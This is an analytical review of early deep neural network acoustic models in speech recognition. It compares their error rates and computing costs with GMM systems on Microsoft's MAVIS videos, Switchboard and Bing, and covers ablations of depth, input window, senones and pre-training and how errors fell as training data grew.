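The 42 test videos came from hearings in several state legislatures, medical reports and training films, popular science talks, internal talks at Microsoft Research, and a Microsoft conference for software developers. Microsoft had no transcribed speech of these kinds for training, so Li and colleagues used models trained on 2,000 hours of Switchboard and Fisher telephone calls, which differed from the videos in microphones, rooms and speaking style.

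The GMM system used discriminative training for both its features (fMPE) and its Gaussians. The full-size network had seven hidden layers of 3,072 units, about 32,000 senones and 157 million weights. It was trained only frame by frame and did not use fMPE features. The table gives word error rates, and "as deployed" means that both systems used the vocabulary adaptation and the GMM system also used speaker adaptation.

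| Source | Hours | GMM, no adaptation | Network, no adaptation | GMM as deployed | Network as deployed | Relative reduction as deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative hearings | 25.5 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 46.8% | 37.8% | 19% |
| Medical topics and training | 11.1 | 39.7% | 30.7% | 33.4% | 27.9% | 16% |
| Popular science talks | 5.8 | 28.9% | 19.6% | 23.8% | 19.0% | 20% |
| Microsoft Research talks | 5.5 | 37.7% | 30.0% | 33.9% | 29.2% | 14% |
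| Developers' conference | 5.7 | 38.6% | 29.2% | 34.1% | 27.4% | 20% |
| Overall | 53.6 | 39.5% | 29.6% | 34.4% | 28.2% | 18% |

The overall figures are plain averages of the five sources, so 5.5 hours of internal talks count as much as 25.5 hours of hearings. Weighting the sources by length raises the deployed error rates to about 38.9% for the GMM system and 31.7% for the network, because the hearings were the hardest material. The relative reduction is still 18%.

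The network helped on every source, but its transcripts were still far from usable. The same network had word error rates of 14.4% and 15.6% on the two telephone benchmarks, about half its average on the videos. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results on the hearings to recording conditions and data compression. A year earlier, Chang had described government archives as "speech-recognition friendly" because they were mostly speech with little background noise.

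Without adaptation, the 25% reduction is close to the 27% and 24% that the network achieved on the two telephone benchmarks against the same type of GMM system. The gain did carry over, as Li and colleagues conclude, but partly because the GMM system also lost much of the benefit of its discriminative training on telephone calls. Discriminative training of the features and bell curves had removed about 20% of its errors on the benchmarks, but it removed only 2% on the videos and raised the error rate slightly on the hearings, from 51.1% to 52.8%. A GMM system with only maximum-likelihood training is a more stable reference point. Compared with that system, the network made about 40% fewer errors on telephone calls and 26% fewer on the videos, so roughly a third of its advantage disappeared when the recordings changed.

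### Why adaptation narrowed the gap

Speaker adaptation lowered the GMM system's average error rate from 39.5% to 36.0%, and vocabulary adaptation then lowered it to 34.4%. The network could use only vocabulary adaptation, which lowered its rate from 29.6% to 28.2%. Vocabulary adaptation helped most on the medical videos, where it removed about 9% of each system's errors.

Knies presented the lack of speaker adaptation as an advantage of the network, since adaptation is resource-intensive. Li and colleagues treated it as a constraint, because their method for adapting the network needed a graphics processor to run efficiently and they did not want to assume that a web service would have one.

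Adaptation might well have lowered the network's error rate too. Deng, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Recent Advances in Deep Learning for Speech Research at Microsoft*, describe networks as harder to adapt than GMMs but report large gains on another large-vocabulary task. Adjusting a linear transform of the network's input using 200 transcribed utterances cut its word error rate from 34.1% to 28.5%. With only five utterances, the same method raised the error rate to 36.5%, presumably because the transform overfitted them. Another method, which penalised the adapted network for moving far from the original, reached 32.1% with five utterances and 27.5% with 200. MAVIS had no transcripts of its customers' recordings, and Deng and colleagues found somewhat smaller gains without transcripts.

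On Aurora 4, a test that varies the background noise and recording channel, they also compared a single-pass network with a GMM system that needed several passes. The network's average word error rate was 13.4%, a 12% relative reduction from the 15.3% of the GMM system, which used discriminative training and explicit noise compensation. But the GMM system did slightly better on the hardest of the test's four parts, with 19.7% against 20.0%. Seide's adapted GMM system had also made fewer errors than the network on mobile-phone calls.

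### What the networks cost to run

Computing time matters for a service that recognises speech in thousands of hours of video. Li and colleagues measured each system's speed as a multiple of real time, so a factor of 3 means three hours of computing for one hour of video. They also tried a smaller network with 2,048 units in each hidden layer, about 18,000 senones and 63 million weights.

| System as deployed | Average word error rate | Computing time |
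|---|---|---|
| GMM with speaker adaptation | 34.4% | 3.7 × real time |
| Full-size network | 28.2% | 3.8 × real time |
| Smaller network | 29.1% | 2.6 × real time |

The full-size network took about as long as the GMM system. Each of its scores needed more computation, but it saved time by skipping the extra recognition pass for speaker adaptation.

The scoring itself was slower because of the way a network shares its work between senones. For the GMM system with 18,000 senones, computing every senone's score for one frame takes about 101 million multiply-and-add operations. The smaller network needs only 63 million. But the decoder drops unlikely paths, so in MAVIS it used only about 30% of the scores. A GMM system can leave out the rest entirely, since each senone has its own bell curves. A network can leave out only part of its output layer, because every output depends on all the hidden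 layers below it. The layer sizes give a rough estimate of the result:

| Operations per frame | GMM, 18,000 senones | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers, always needed | none | 26 million |
| All senone scores | 101 million | 37 million |
| Total if the decoder needs every score | 101 million | 63 million |
| Total if the decoder needs 30% of scores | 30 million | 37 million |

So the network goes from needing about 40% fewer operations to needing about 25% more. Engineers had also spent years finding shortcuts for Gaussian mixtures, but Li and colleagues did not yet have equivalents for networks.

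Even the partial saving in the output layer needed a small change to the formula. The sum in the softmax function would force the program to compute all 32,000 senones, but it is the same for every senone in a given frame, so it cannot affect which path wins. The decoder therefore used

score(q) = w_q · v + b_q − log p(q)

where v holds the outputs of the last hidden layer, w_q and b_q are the weights and bias of senone q, and p(q) is its prior. The program could now compute the score of one senone without touching the others, and it no longer had to calculate any exponentials.

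Memory was another bottleneck on the ordinary Intel processors that MAVIS used. Reading tens of millions of weights from main memory for each frame is slow, so the program processed several frames at a time and read the weights once per batch. It could use batches of eight frames for the hidden layers, but used four for the output layer because larger batches would have wasted work on scores that the decoder did not need. Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao (2011), in *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs*, recommended similar batching at Google, along with arranging the data carefully and using processor instructions that handle several numbers at once.

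In separate offline measurements, Li and colleagues split the time spent on each 10-millisecond frame of the MAVIS videos:

| Network | Hidden layers | Output layer | Search through words and states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 6.4 ms | 4.0 ms | 17.4 ms | 27.8 ms |
| Full-size | 12.1 ms | 6.3 ms | 14.4 ms | 32.8 ms |

The search took only 10.1 milliseconds per frame with the smaller network on telephone calls. On unfamiliar recordings, the acoustic scores distinguish correct paths from incorrect ones less clearly, so more paths stay close to the best one and the decoder has to follow them all. The decoder spent less time on these extra paths with the full-size network, probably because its scores were better, and this offset some of the time its additional weights required.

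The smaller network measured about 15% faster than the full-size one in these offline tests and about 30% faster in the live service. Li and colleagues call the live timings "somewhat unreliable" and suspect that the servers were moving data between memory and disk.

### What Microsoft and others claimed

Knies's announcement gave an error reduction of 10–20% and about 30% less processing time than the best GMM systems. It did not identify the network, but Microsoft probably released the smaller one or one much like it. Compared with the adapted GMM system, the smaller network made 15% fewer errors on average, with reductions of 11% to 18% on individual sources, and took 30% less time. The full-size network made 18% fewer errors but saved no time. The accuracy claim was modest and well supported. The speed claim is weaker because it seems to rest on the unreliable live timings. If the smaller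 network was actually only 15% faster than the full-size one, it would have taken about 13% less time than the GMM system.

Other accounts associated the larger benchmark figures with the service. Bengio and colleagues mention the 2012 release of MAVIS and then write that its creators cut word errors by about 30% on four benchmarks, for example from 27.4% to 18.5%. Those numbers come from the Fisher telephone calls, not from MAVIS. A post on Microsoft's corporate blog similarly quoted the 33% improvement and added that "this is all being rolled in to the MAVIS system".

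The most widely reported claim came from Rick Rashid, Microsoft's chief research officer, on 25 October 2012. Speaking in English to about 2,000 people in Tianjin, China, he had a computer display his words as text, translate them into Chinese and speak the translation in an imitation of his voice. The translated part lasted eight sentences (Knies, *Microsoft Research Asia Wows Asia Pacific Academics*). Rashid wrote afterwards, in *Microsoft Research shows a promising new breakthrough in speech translation technology* (2012), that the best earlier systems had word error rates of 20–25% "on arbitrary speech", and that deep networks had reduced errors by over 30%, from one word in four or five to one in seven or eight.

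Rashid did not name the test, but it was almost certainly Switchboard. Deng and colleagues, writing a few months later, describe the error rate on that benchmark falling from 23% to as low as 13%, or from one word in 4.3 to one in 7.7. "Arbitrary speech" was too broad a description, because on the MAVIS videos, which were much closer to arbitrary speech, the adapted GMM system got about one word in three wrong and the full-size network still missed more than one in four.

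Several Microsoft researchers also described the period before 2011 as one without progress. John Platt told Communications of the ACM that core speech recognition had been "stuck at about 24% for more than a decade", and he and Li Deng wrote in slides for Microsoft Research (2013) that there had been no improvement for over ten years. The 24% matches the single-pass GMM baseline of Seide's group on Hub5'00, but the group's best GMM system had already reached 17.1% on the same recordings.

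The slides also put the error rate in Rashid's demonstration at under 7%, and MIT Technology Review repeated the figure as 7%. That is about half the rate Rashid claimed for deep networks in general, and neither source explains how Microsoft measured it. A short talk by one practised speaker with a good microphone is much easier to recognise than a telephone call between strangers. Microsoft had also built Rashid's synthetic voice from about an hour of his earlier speeches, and it did not publish whether it had adapted the recogniser to him as well. *Speech-to-speech translation*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, praised the demonstration but called it an evolutionary step, and warned that speakers in public demonstrations have usually rehearsed with the system.

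## Which parts of the new model produced the gain?

The tests on Bing, Switchboard and MAVIS swapped one whole acoustic model for another, so they don't show which parts produced the gain. Unlike a GMM system, the new model took in 11 frames at once and passed them through several hidden layers. It differed from the hybrids of the 1990s in its depth, senone outputs and pre-trained starting weights. Researchers at Microsoft, the University of Toronto and the Chinese speech company iFlytek changed these features one at a time. Senones account for most of the improvement over older neural networks, while the wide window and extra layers together account for most of the lead over GMMs. Pre-training made little difference to deep networks trained on hundreds of hours of labelled speech.

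### Step by step on Switchboard

Seide and colleagues built up their Switchboard network in stages and measured the word error rate at each stage. Every network in the table had 9,304 senone outputs and was pre-trained with RBMs.

| Acoustic model | Adjustable values | Hub5'00 | Fisher calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM system with discriminative training | 29.4 million | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame of input | 43.6 million | 26.0% | 29.4% |
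| + five neighbouring frames on each side | 45.1 million | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Same number of weights in seven hidden layers | 45.1 million | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| + labels from the network's own alignment | 45.1 million | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| + smallest weights removed | 15.2 million | 16.1% | 18.5% |

Replacing the bell curves with a neural network did not reduce errors by itself. The one-frame network received the same 39 numbers as the GMM system and had about 50% more adjustable values, yet it made 10% more errors on Hub5'00. Adding the neighbouring frames cut the network's errors by 14%, nearly twice the reduction GMM systems got from their own methods of using neighbouring frames. With those frames, the shallow network made 5% fewer errors than the GMM system.

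Depth then removed another 24% of the errors on both test sets. The researchers gave the one-layer network 4,634 hidden units so that it would have as many weights as the seven-layer network. About 96% of the one-layer network's weights connect the hidden units to the senone outputs. In the seven-layer network, more than half of the weights connect one hidden layer to the next, so they shape features that all the senones share.

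The realignment removed 4–5% of the remaining errors. To remove small weights, the researchers first made at least four passes of ordinary training. They then set every weight below a threshold to zero and continued training, resetting to zero any weight that stayed below half the threshold. This removed two-thirds of the weights. Accuracy improved by 0.3 points on Hub5'00, the development set, but by only 0.1 on the Fisher calls, so the gain may be partly luck. More interestingly, the finished network needed only about half as many values as the GMM system. The extra weights may still have been useful during training, since removing small weights too early made the network worse.

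### Senones and the older neural networks

The Switchboard networks all predicted senones, so that experiment cannot show what senones contributed. Dahl and colleagues tested this on Bing voice search. These figures are for the development set, on which the best GMM system scored 65.5%:

| Network | Sentence accuracy |
|---|---|
| One layer of 1,500 units, context-independent labels aligned by a monophone GMM system | 55.5% |
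| Same, aligned by a triphone GMM system | 59.1% |
| Same, with 2,000 units | 59.3% |
| Same, with senone labels | 68.1% |
| Five layers instead of one | 70.3% |
| + labels from the MPE-trained GMM system | 70.7% |
| + re-estimated transitions and realignment by the network | 71.8% |

The change to senone labels raised accuracy by 8.8 points, or 22% fewer failed queries, the largest gain from any single design choice in the analysis. With context-independent labels, a network has to treat the vowels in "mood" and "cool" as the same sound, and the decoder gives them the same score. Senone labels let the network separate the two vowels and carry more information, up to 9.6 bits per frame instead of about 7.

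However, the GMM system used the same 761 senones. The 8.8-point gain from senones therefore explains why the new networks beat the older ones, which mostly predicted phones, but not why they beat GMMs. With context-independent labels, the network scored 6.2 points below the best GMM system, much like the hybrids of the 1990s. With senones, it scored 2.6 points above that system, even with a single hidden layer.

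Better labels helped most when the original labels were poor. Replacing the monophone alignment with a triphone one added 3.6 points without any change to the network. Taking the alignment from the MPE-trained system instead of the ML-trained triphone system added only 0.4.

Adding layers helped much less on Bing than on Switchboard. Going from one layer to five removed 7% of the sentence errors on Bing, compared with 29% of the word errors on Switchboard. The Switchboard set had 13 times as much training speech and 12 times as many senones, and the two tests used different error measures, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

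### Neighbouring frames or depth?

How much credit the frames deserve, and how much the depth, depends on the order in which one adds them. Seide's group widened the window first and added layers afterwards. Pan, Liu and colleagues, in *Investigation of Deep Neural Networks (DNN) for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, also added layers to networks that received only one frame. They trained on about 320 hours of telephone speech, most of it from Switchboard, and tested on calls from NIST's 1998 and 2001 evaluations. The word error rates for 2001 were:

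| Input | GMM with MPE training | One hidden layer | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 32.8% | 35.4% | 34.8% | 33.1% |
| 11 frames | not tested | 31.4% | 25.6% | 23.7% |

With one frame of input, even the five-layer network did slightly worse than the GMM system, though on the 1998 calls it did slightly better, with a word error rate of 42.6% against 43.4%. Pan and colleagues concluded that the gain came almost entirely from the wide input window, and that a deep network is not necessarily a better model than a GMM for ordinary speech features.

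Their own figures support the weaker claim that the wide window was necessary but helped a shallow network little. Starting from one layer and one frame, the wide window alone reduces the error rate by 4.0 points and the extra layers alone reduce it by 2.3. Together they reduce it by 11.7 points, almost twice the sum. The window therefore appears to contribute 9.4 points if it is added after the layers, while the layers appear to contribute 7.7 if they are added after the window. With 11 frames, the one-layer network made only 4% fewer errors than the GMM system, while the five-layer network made 28% fewer.

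The "one frame" in this test had some context, because its 39 numbers include rates of change computed from neighbouring frames. Pan and colleagues also did not try a GMM on 11 frames. They argue that the frames overlap so much that the calculation of each bell curve's spread would break down. That is a good reason to expect failure, but GMM engineers had indirect ways of using context, and Seide's group puts the benefit at roughly half of what its shallow network gained.

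Most of the benefit came from the nearest frames. Pan and colleagues varied the window of a six-layer network on 70 hours of recordings from computer-run tests of spoken Mandarin. The GMM system had a character error rate of 16.7%.

| Frames in the window | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character error rate | 17.0% | 14.2% | 13.7% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.4% | 13.6% |

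One neighbour on each side accounts for 2.8 of the 3.6 points. Beyond seven frames the differences are too small to mean much.

A network's tolerance for large, overlapping inputs has limits. Mohamed, Hinton and Penn (2012), in *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling*, padded the 39 MFCC numbers for each TIMIT frame with random noise to make 123. The phone error rate rose from 24.3% to 26.3% for a one-layer network and from 23.8% to 25.1% for a three-layer network. The networks had not learned to ignore the noise. With 123 filter-bank numbers instead, the error rates were 23.5% and 22.7%, so the larger input did not itself cause the increase. Pan and colleagues likewise found that replacing MFCCs with filter-bank energies cut errors by about 3% on the Mandarin task.

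### Where extra layers stopped helping

Seide's group measured networks of many depths on Hub5'00. Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, set the results beside those of one-layer networks with the same number of weights:

| Hidden layers of 2,048 units | Weights | Word error rate | One wide layer with as many weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 million | 24.2% | – |
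| 2 | 24.1 million | 20.4% | – |
| 3 | 28.3 million | 18.4% | – |
| 4 | 32.5 million | 17.8% | – |
| 5 | 36.7 million | 17.2% | 22.5% |
| 7 | 45.1 million | 17.1% | 22.6% |
| 9 | 53.5 million | 17.0% | – |

(The 22.6% appears to be for the same one-layer network that Seide's group lists at 22.4%.)

Adding a second layer cut the word error rate by 3.8 points, and adding a third cut it by another 2.0. Going from one layer to nine cut it by 7.2 points in total, with 5.8 of those gained by the third layer and 7.0 by the fifth. Further layers made little difference, since 0.1 points on this test is about 21 words out of 21,400. A network with 11 layers did no better than the one with nine.

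Widening a single layer was a poor substitute for adding layers. A single layer of 16,000 units has about 156 million weights, more than three times as many as the seven-layer network, but its word error rate was 22.1%. Three layers of 2,048 units had an error rate 3.7 points lower with less than a fifth of the weights. Dahl's team had seen the same pattern on Bing, where one layer of 16,000 units reached 68.6% accuracy and five smaller layers with slightly fewer weights reached 70.3%. On TIMIT, Mohamed and colleagues found a phone error rate of 24.5% for one layer of 2,048 units and 23.6% for four layers of 512. The advantage of depth is one of the best-supported findings of the period because it appeared on three tasks and in two laboratories.

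The depth at which extra layers stopped helping much is less likely to hold for other systems. Five layers of 3,072 units also scored 17.0%, so widening an already deep network did not help much either. But all these networks were trained on the same 309 hours of speech with the same method, and either could have set the limit. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury note that the derivatives tend to shrink as backpropagation carries them down through many layers, which makes very deep networks hard to train. The gains may have levelled off because of the data and training method used in 2011, rather than because more depth could not help.

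### Pre-training lost its importance

In the early papers, researchers gave pre-training much of the credit for making deep networks practical. Dahl and colleagues wrote that it was hard to use more than two hidden layers well with backpropagation alone, and they called pre-training "generally helpful, rarely hurtful, and sometimes essential". Their test covered only one and two layers. With one layer, pre-training made no real difference on Bing. With two, it raised development-set accuracy from 68.2% to 69.6% and lowered the share of misclassified frames from 32.8% to 31.1%. On TIMIT, pre-training lowered phone error by about one percentage point.

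On Switchboard, pre-training helped less as networks got deeper, the opposite of what would be expected if it made depth possible. Seide and colleagues compared pre-trained networks with networks trained from random starting weights. The random start gave a word error rate nearly two points higher with two or three hidden layers, but only 0.3 points higher with seven. A seven-layer network without pre-training therefore had a word error rate of about 17.4%, still 26% fewer errors than the GMM system made.

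Seide and colleagues attribute the trend to two approximations in RBM training: contrastive divergence, and the use of each layer's average outputs as training data for the next. They believe the errors from these approximations add up as the network gets deeper. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The amount of training speech cannot explain the trend, because it was the same at every depth. It may explain, though, why pre-training helped less overall than expected.

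They also tried a simpler method, which they called discriminative pre-training:

1. Train a network with one hidden layer to predict senones.
2. Discard its output layer, and add a second hidden layer and a new output layer with random weights.
3. Train the whole network again.
4. Repeat until the network has as many layers as needed, then fine-tune it in the usual way.

At first, the group trained the network fully at each stage, and the results came close to those of RBM pre-training. Stopping each stage after one pass through the speech, with a large learning rate, worked better. With seven layers, the error rate was about 16.8%, 0.3 points lower than with RBMs. The method needs only backpropagation, so engineers have one algorithm to maintain instead of two. But it needs labels from the start, whereas RBMs can learn from untranscribed speech.

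By November 2012 Hinton and colleagues, including several of the people who had introduced pre-training to speech recognition, had changed their account of the gain. They wrote that, in retrospect, most of it came from using neighbouring frames and from modelling senones. They added that carefully scaling the random starting weights could save nearly as much training time as pre-training, with less effort. But they reported that pre-training still improved test results, "sometimes by a significant amount", and expected it to help far more in languages with little transcribed speech.

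Their summary sentence leaves out depth, which is surprising given the Switchboard results, although they mention the strong modelling power of deeper networks elsewhere in the paper. A few months later Deng and colleagues named three factors: greater depth, sensible starting weights combined with much faster hardware, and more context-dependent outputs. They called RBM-style pre-training unnecessary with a very large amount of labelled speech. The Switchboard experiments support this, but they don't show that the deep networks of 2009 and 2010 would have worked as well without pre-training, since the speech datasets were smaller and few people then knew how to choose good random weights.

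### What the hidden layers learned

Yu and colleagues tried to explain why depth helped by measuring what the layers do to small differences in the input, such as those between two speakers saying the same sound. If the outputs y_i of one layer change by small amounts Δy_i, the output of unit j in the next layer changes by approximately

Δy_j ≈ y_j · (1 − y_j) · Σ_i w_ij · Δy_i

The factor y_j(1 − y_j) is the slope of the logistic function. It is largest, at 0.25, when the unit's output is 0.5, and is only 0.02 when the output is 0.98. In a six-layer network trained on 30 hours of Switchboard speech, many units had outputs close to 0 or 1, and 98% of the weights above the input layer were smaller than 0.5 in magnitude. Small slopes and small weights both tend to make changes smaller.

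Yu and colleagues then calculated, frame by frame, the largest factor by which each layer could enlarge a small change in its input. Averaged over six hours of speech, this factor was below one in every layer. If it were 0.8 in each, a small change would shrink to about a quarter of its size after six layers. For some frames the factor was above one, which Yu and colleagues say is necessary because a network must enlarge the differences that separate one senone from another.

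This fits the earlier finding that vocal tract normalisation did little for a deep network. It also fits the maps that Mohamed and colleagues drew of their TIMIT network, using two sentences that all the test speakers had read. Frames of the same sound from different speakers often lay far apart in the inputs but much closer together in the eighth layer. The extent of the effect is uncertain. Pan and colleagues found that vocal tract normalisation with stretching factors from a GMM system still cut the errors of a six-layer network by about 3%, while Seide's group had found no gain from such factors.

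The smoothing works only near the training data. Yu and colleagues demonstrated this with mobile voice searches recorded at 16,000 samples per second and copies that they reduced to 8,000, which removes all sound above 4,000 hertz. They represented each frame by the energies in 29 frequency bands and set the top seven bands to zero for the reduced recordings. The word error rates of two seven-layer networks were:

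| Training speech | Full recordings | Reduced recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 269 hours, all full | 27.5% | 53.5% |
| 72 hours full, 197 hours reduced | 28.3% | 29.3% |

The network trained only on full recordings got more than half the words wrong on reduced ones. A second network, trained on both kinds, had a word error rate less than one point higher than the first on full recordings, and it did almost as well on the reduced recordings as on the full ones.

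Yu and colleagues also compared the hidden layers' outputs for the two versions of the same frame. In the network trained without reduced speech, the average distance between them fell from 13.3 in the first layer to 5.3 in the seventh, though it rose from 8.0 in the third layer to 9.0 in the fifth. The final senone probabilities still differed greatly. In the network with mixed training, the distance was 7.3 in the first layer and 3.1 in the seventh, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the senone probabilities was only about a ninth as large.

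Noise gave a similar result. When trained on a mixture of clean and noisy speech, the network had a word error rate of 13.4% on Aurora 4, equalling the best published GMM system, which adapted to both the noise and the speaker. When trained only on clean speech, it had an error rate of 30.6%. The 13.4% figure calls for some caution because the test used the same six kinds of noise as the training set, though at higher levels. Yu and colleagues did not train a GMM system on the same restricted recordings, so the two experiments don't show whether GMMs cope better or worse with unfamiliar speech. On the MAVIS videos, the network still beat the GMM system, but by a smaller margin.

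### Explaining the lead over GMMs

*A Comparative Analytic Study* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2014) found that a deep network lowered the error rate for every phoneme, by between 15.6% and 39.8% compared with a GMM, and was particularly good at separating certain consonants that GMMs find hard. It also did better at every noise level the study tested. An explanation of the gain therefore has to apply to speech in general.

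The experiments support the explanation that deep networks turn a wide window of sound into better features. In IBM's broadcast news test, a GMM system trained on a deep network's features did as well as the network that scored senones directly. GMMs were therefore adequate for the final step once the hidden layers had processed the sound, but they were weak at handling the original sound, especially several frames at once.

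It is harder to explain why GMMs should be weak at this. Hinton and colleagues compared speech to points on a curved surface, but this was a belief that motivated the work, and none of the ablations measured the shape of the data. Pan and colleagues found that a deep network didn't beat a GMM on single frames, but this doesn't refute the argument, which concerns windows of hundreds of numbers in which neighbouring frames constrain one another.

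Dahl and colleagues offer a related argument about learning from limited examples. A GMM in effect divides the space of possible frames into regions, each with its own bell curve, and what it learns in one region does not carry over to the others. This makes some functions impractical to learn. Suppose there are 20 on-off inputs and the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of them are on. Changing any one input changes the answer, so a model that treats each region separately needs 2^20, or about a million, regions. A network with several layers can compute the same answer with far fewer units by combining the inputs in stages. Yoshua Bengio and others had proved results of this kind for decision trees and some other methods. Dahl and colleagues said it remained to be seen whether the sounds of speech vary in such a complicated way. Their 16% reduction in errors is consistent with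 the argument, but also with several others.

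## Did the early results show that more data would keep reducing errors?

On every large task that the four groups tried, a deep network trained on the same amount of speech or less made fewer errors than a Gaussian mixture model (GMM). Tests on one training set each don't show whether networks would keep improving with more speech, or whether their relative error reduction, the share of the GMM system's errors that the network avoided, would grow. GMM systems also improve with more speech, so the relative reduction would stay the same if both models improved at the same rate and shrink if the GMM improved faster. Finding out requires training both models on at least two amounts of speech while keeping the rest of the set-up the same, which very few people did between 2010 and 2012.

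The 16% error reduction on Bing, with 24 hours of training speech, and the 33% reduction on Switchboard, with 309 hours, do not establish a trend, because the tests differed in much more than the amount of speech. The Bing test counted failed queries of about two words, while the Switchboard test counted wrong words in conversations. The Bing network had five hidden layers and 761 senones, the Switchboard network had seven layers and 9,304 senones, and each was compared with a different GMM system. Google used the largest training set, 5,870 hours, and got a reduction of only 23%.

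Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, a post on Google's research blog, attributed the revival of neural networks to larger databases of speech, more computing power and a better understanding of how to scale the algorithms. The role of computing power is convincing, because the Bing team estimated that its four days of training would have taken about three months without a graphics processor. The role of larger databases is less convincing, because the Bing network overtook the GMM system with only 24 hours of speech, and GMM systems had been trained on far more than that for years. Nguyen, Xiang and colleagues (2005), in *The BBN RT04 English Broadcast News Transcription System*, reported about 22% fewer word errors than their previous GMM system, and thousands of hours of extra recordings made the biggest contribution.

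### Twice as much speech on Bing

In a follow-up to the Bing experiment, Yu and colleagues ran the first test that varied the amount of speech, doubling it from 24 hours to 48 in two ways. When they used the extra 24 hours only for pre-training, which needs no transcripts, sentence accuracy rose from 69.6% to 69.8%, or about 25 more correct queries out of 12,758. When they used the same amount of extra speech with labels for fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 71.7%, a 7% reduction in failed queries.

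The contrast between labelled and unlabelled speech makes sense if pre-training mainly gives the weights a reasonable starting point, since 24 hours was apparently enough for that. Additional labels were more useful, as doubling the labelled speech took the Bing network from more than two weights per labelled frame to about one. The result was disappointing for the hope that pre-training would let engineers improve a recogniser with large amounts of untranscribed speech.

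The four groups' joint 2012 review, which gives these accuracies, has no figure for a GMM system trained on 48 hours. The experiment therefore shows that the network improved with more labelled speech, but not how its lead over GMM systems changed. The two maximum-likelihood systems on the same task give a rough idea of how much a GMM system would have gained. Zweig and Nguyen's system had nearly 90 times as much speech as the Bing team's but made only 6% fewer sentence errors, about the same reduction the network got from a single doubling. This suggests that the network's lead would have grown, but only weakly, because most of the labels for the extra speech came from users' clicks.

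### From 309 hours of calls to 2,000

Li and colleagues ran a much better test while preparing the networks for MAVIS. They trained GMM systems and seven-layer networks on the 309 hours of Switchboard and on 2,000 hours of Switchboard and Fisher calls. They have results for both models on both training sets with 18,000 senones. The language model stayed the same, so the changes in error come from the acoustic model.

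To compare how fast two models improve, it helps to assume that errors follow a power law:

error = a × D^(−b)

Here D is the number of hours of training speech, a is a constant for the model and test, and b describes how quickly errors fall. Every doubling of the speech multiplies the error rate by 2^(−b). If b is 0.1, a doubling removes about 7% of the errors, and if b is 1, it removes half of them. Two measurements are enough to work out b:

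b = ln(E₁ / E₂) / ln(D₂ / D₁)

For the network on the Fisher calls, the error rate fell from 19.3% to 16.3%. The logarithm of 19.3 / 16.3 is 0.169 and the logarithm of 2,000 / 309 is 1.868, so b is 0.09. The same calculation for all four cases gives:

| Test set | Model | Error, 309 hours | Error, 2,000 hours | Relative reduction | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub5'00 | GMM | 26.1% | 24.3% | 7% | 0.04 |
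| Hub5'00 | Network | 16.7% | 15.2% | 9% | 0.05 |
| Fisher calls | GMM | 30.3% | 25.7% | 15% | 0.09 |
| Fisher calls | Network | 19.3% | 16.3% | 16% | 0.09 |

Both the network and the GMM system improved with more speech, at almost the same rate. The network's error rate went from 36.0% to 37.4% below the GMM system's on Hub5'00, and from 36.3% to 36.6% below it on the Fisher calls. If the network had improved only as fast as the GMM system on Hub5'00, its error rate with 2,000 hours would have been about 15.5% instead of 15.2%, a difference of about 75 words out of 21,400.

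Changing the model also reduced errors much more than adding speech did. With 309 hours of training speech, replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network removed 36% of the errors. Increasing the training speech to 2,000 hours removed between 7% and 16%, depending on the model and the test. The network trained on 309 hours made far fewer errors than the GMM system trained on 2,000.

With exponents this small, adding data alone would reduce errors slowly. Halving the errors would take about 2,000 times as much speech with b at 0.09, and about a million times as much with b at 0.05. These extrapolations go far beyond anything the experiment covered, and there are several reasons not to trust them.

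A power law fits any two points exactly, and so do many other curves. The network's results on the Fisher calls also fit a rule in which each doubling of the speech removes 1.1 percentage points from the error rate. For 20,000 hours, the power law predicts an error rate of 13.2% and the fixed-step rule predicts 12.6%, which are hard to tell apart. For two million hours, the predictions are 8.7% and 5.2%. Results for a third or fourth amount of speech might have shown which curve was closer, or whether errors were levelling off, but Li and colleagues had results for only two.

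Most of the added speech came from the Fisher collection, which also supplied the Fisher test calls, and both models gained about twice as much on those calls as on Hub5'00. Part of the Fisher gain probably came from the added speech's similarity to the test rather than its quantity. Most Hub5'00 speakers already appeared in the 309 hours of Switchboard, which gave the smaller training set an unusual advantage on that test and would make the gain from more data look smaller. For more speech of the same general kind, the true value of b may lie between 0.05 and 0.09.

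The training labels also differed: the 309-hour networks in this comparison learned from the GMM system's labels throughout, while the 2,000-hour network apparently learned from realigned labels. In another experiment on the 309 hours, realigning the speech with the network lowered its error rate by 0.6 points on both tests. If the 18,000-senone network had gained as much, its lead on 309 hours would have been about 38%, and the extra speech would have reduced that lead by one or two points instead of raising it slightly.

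### Against a better GMM system

The GMM systems in that comparison had only maximum-likelihood training. *Pipelined Back-Propagation for Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Eversole and colleagues, 2012), from the same Microsoft group, gives a second pair of results, this time against GMM systems with boosted MMI training. The GMM error rate fell from 23.6% to 21.7% on Hub5'00 and from 27.4% to 23.0% on the Fisher calls when the training speech increased from 309 to 2,000 hours. The table shows how far a network with 2,048 units per layer and about 32,000 senones outperformed these systems.

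| Network | Lead on Hub5'00 | Lead on the Fisher calls |
|---|---|---|
| 309 hours, labels from the GMM system | 31% | 29% |
| 309 hours, realigned labels | 33% | 31% |
| 2,000 hours | 31% | 30% |

Chen and colleagues do not say which kind of labels the 2,000-hour network had, so either of the first two rows could be the right comparison. The network's lead grew by about a point in one and shrank by about a point in the other. Discriminative training made the GMM systems harder to beat but didn't change the conclusion that both models improved at about the same rate.

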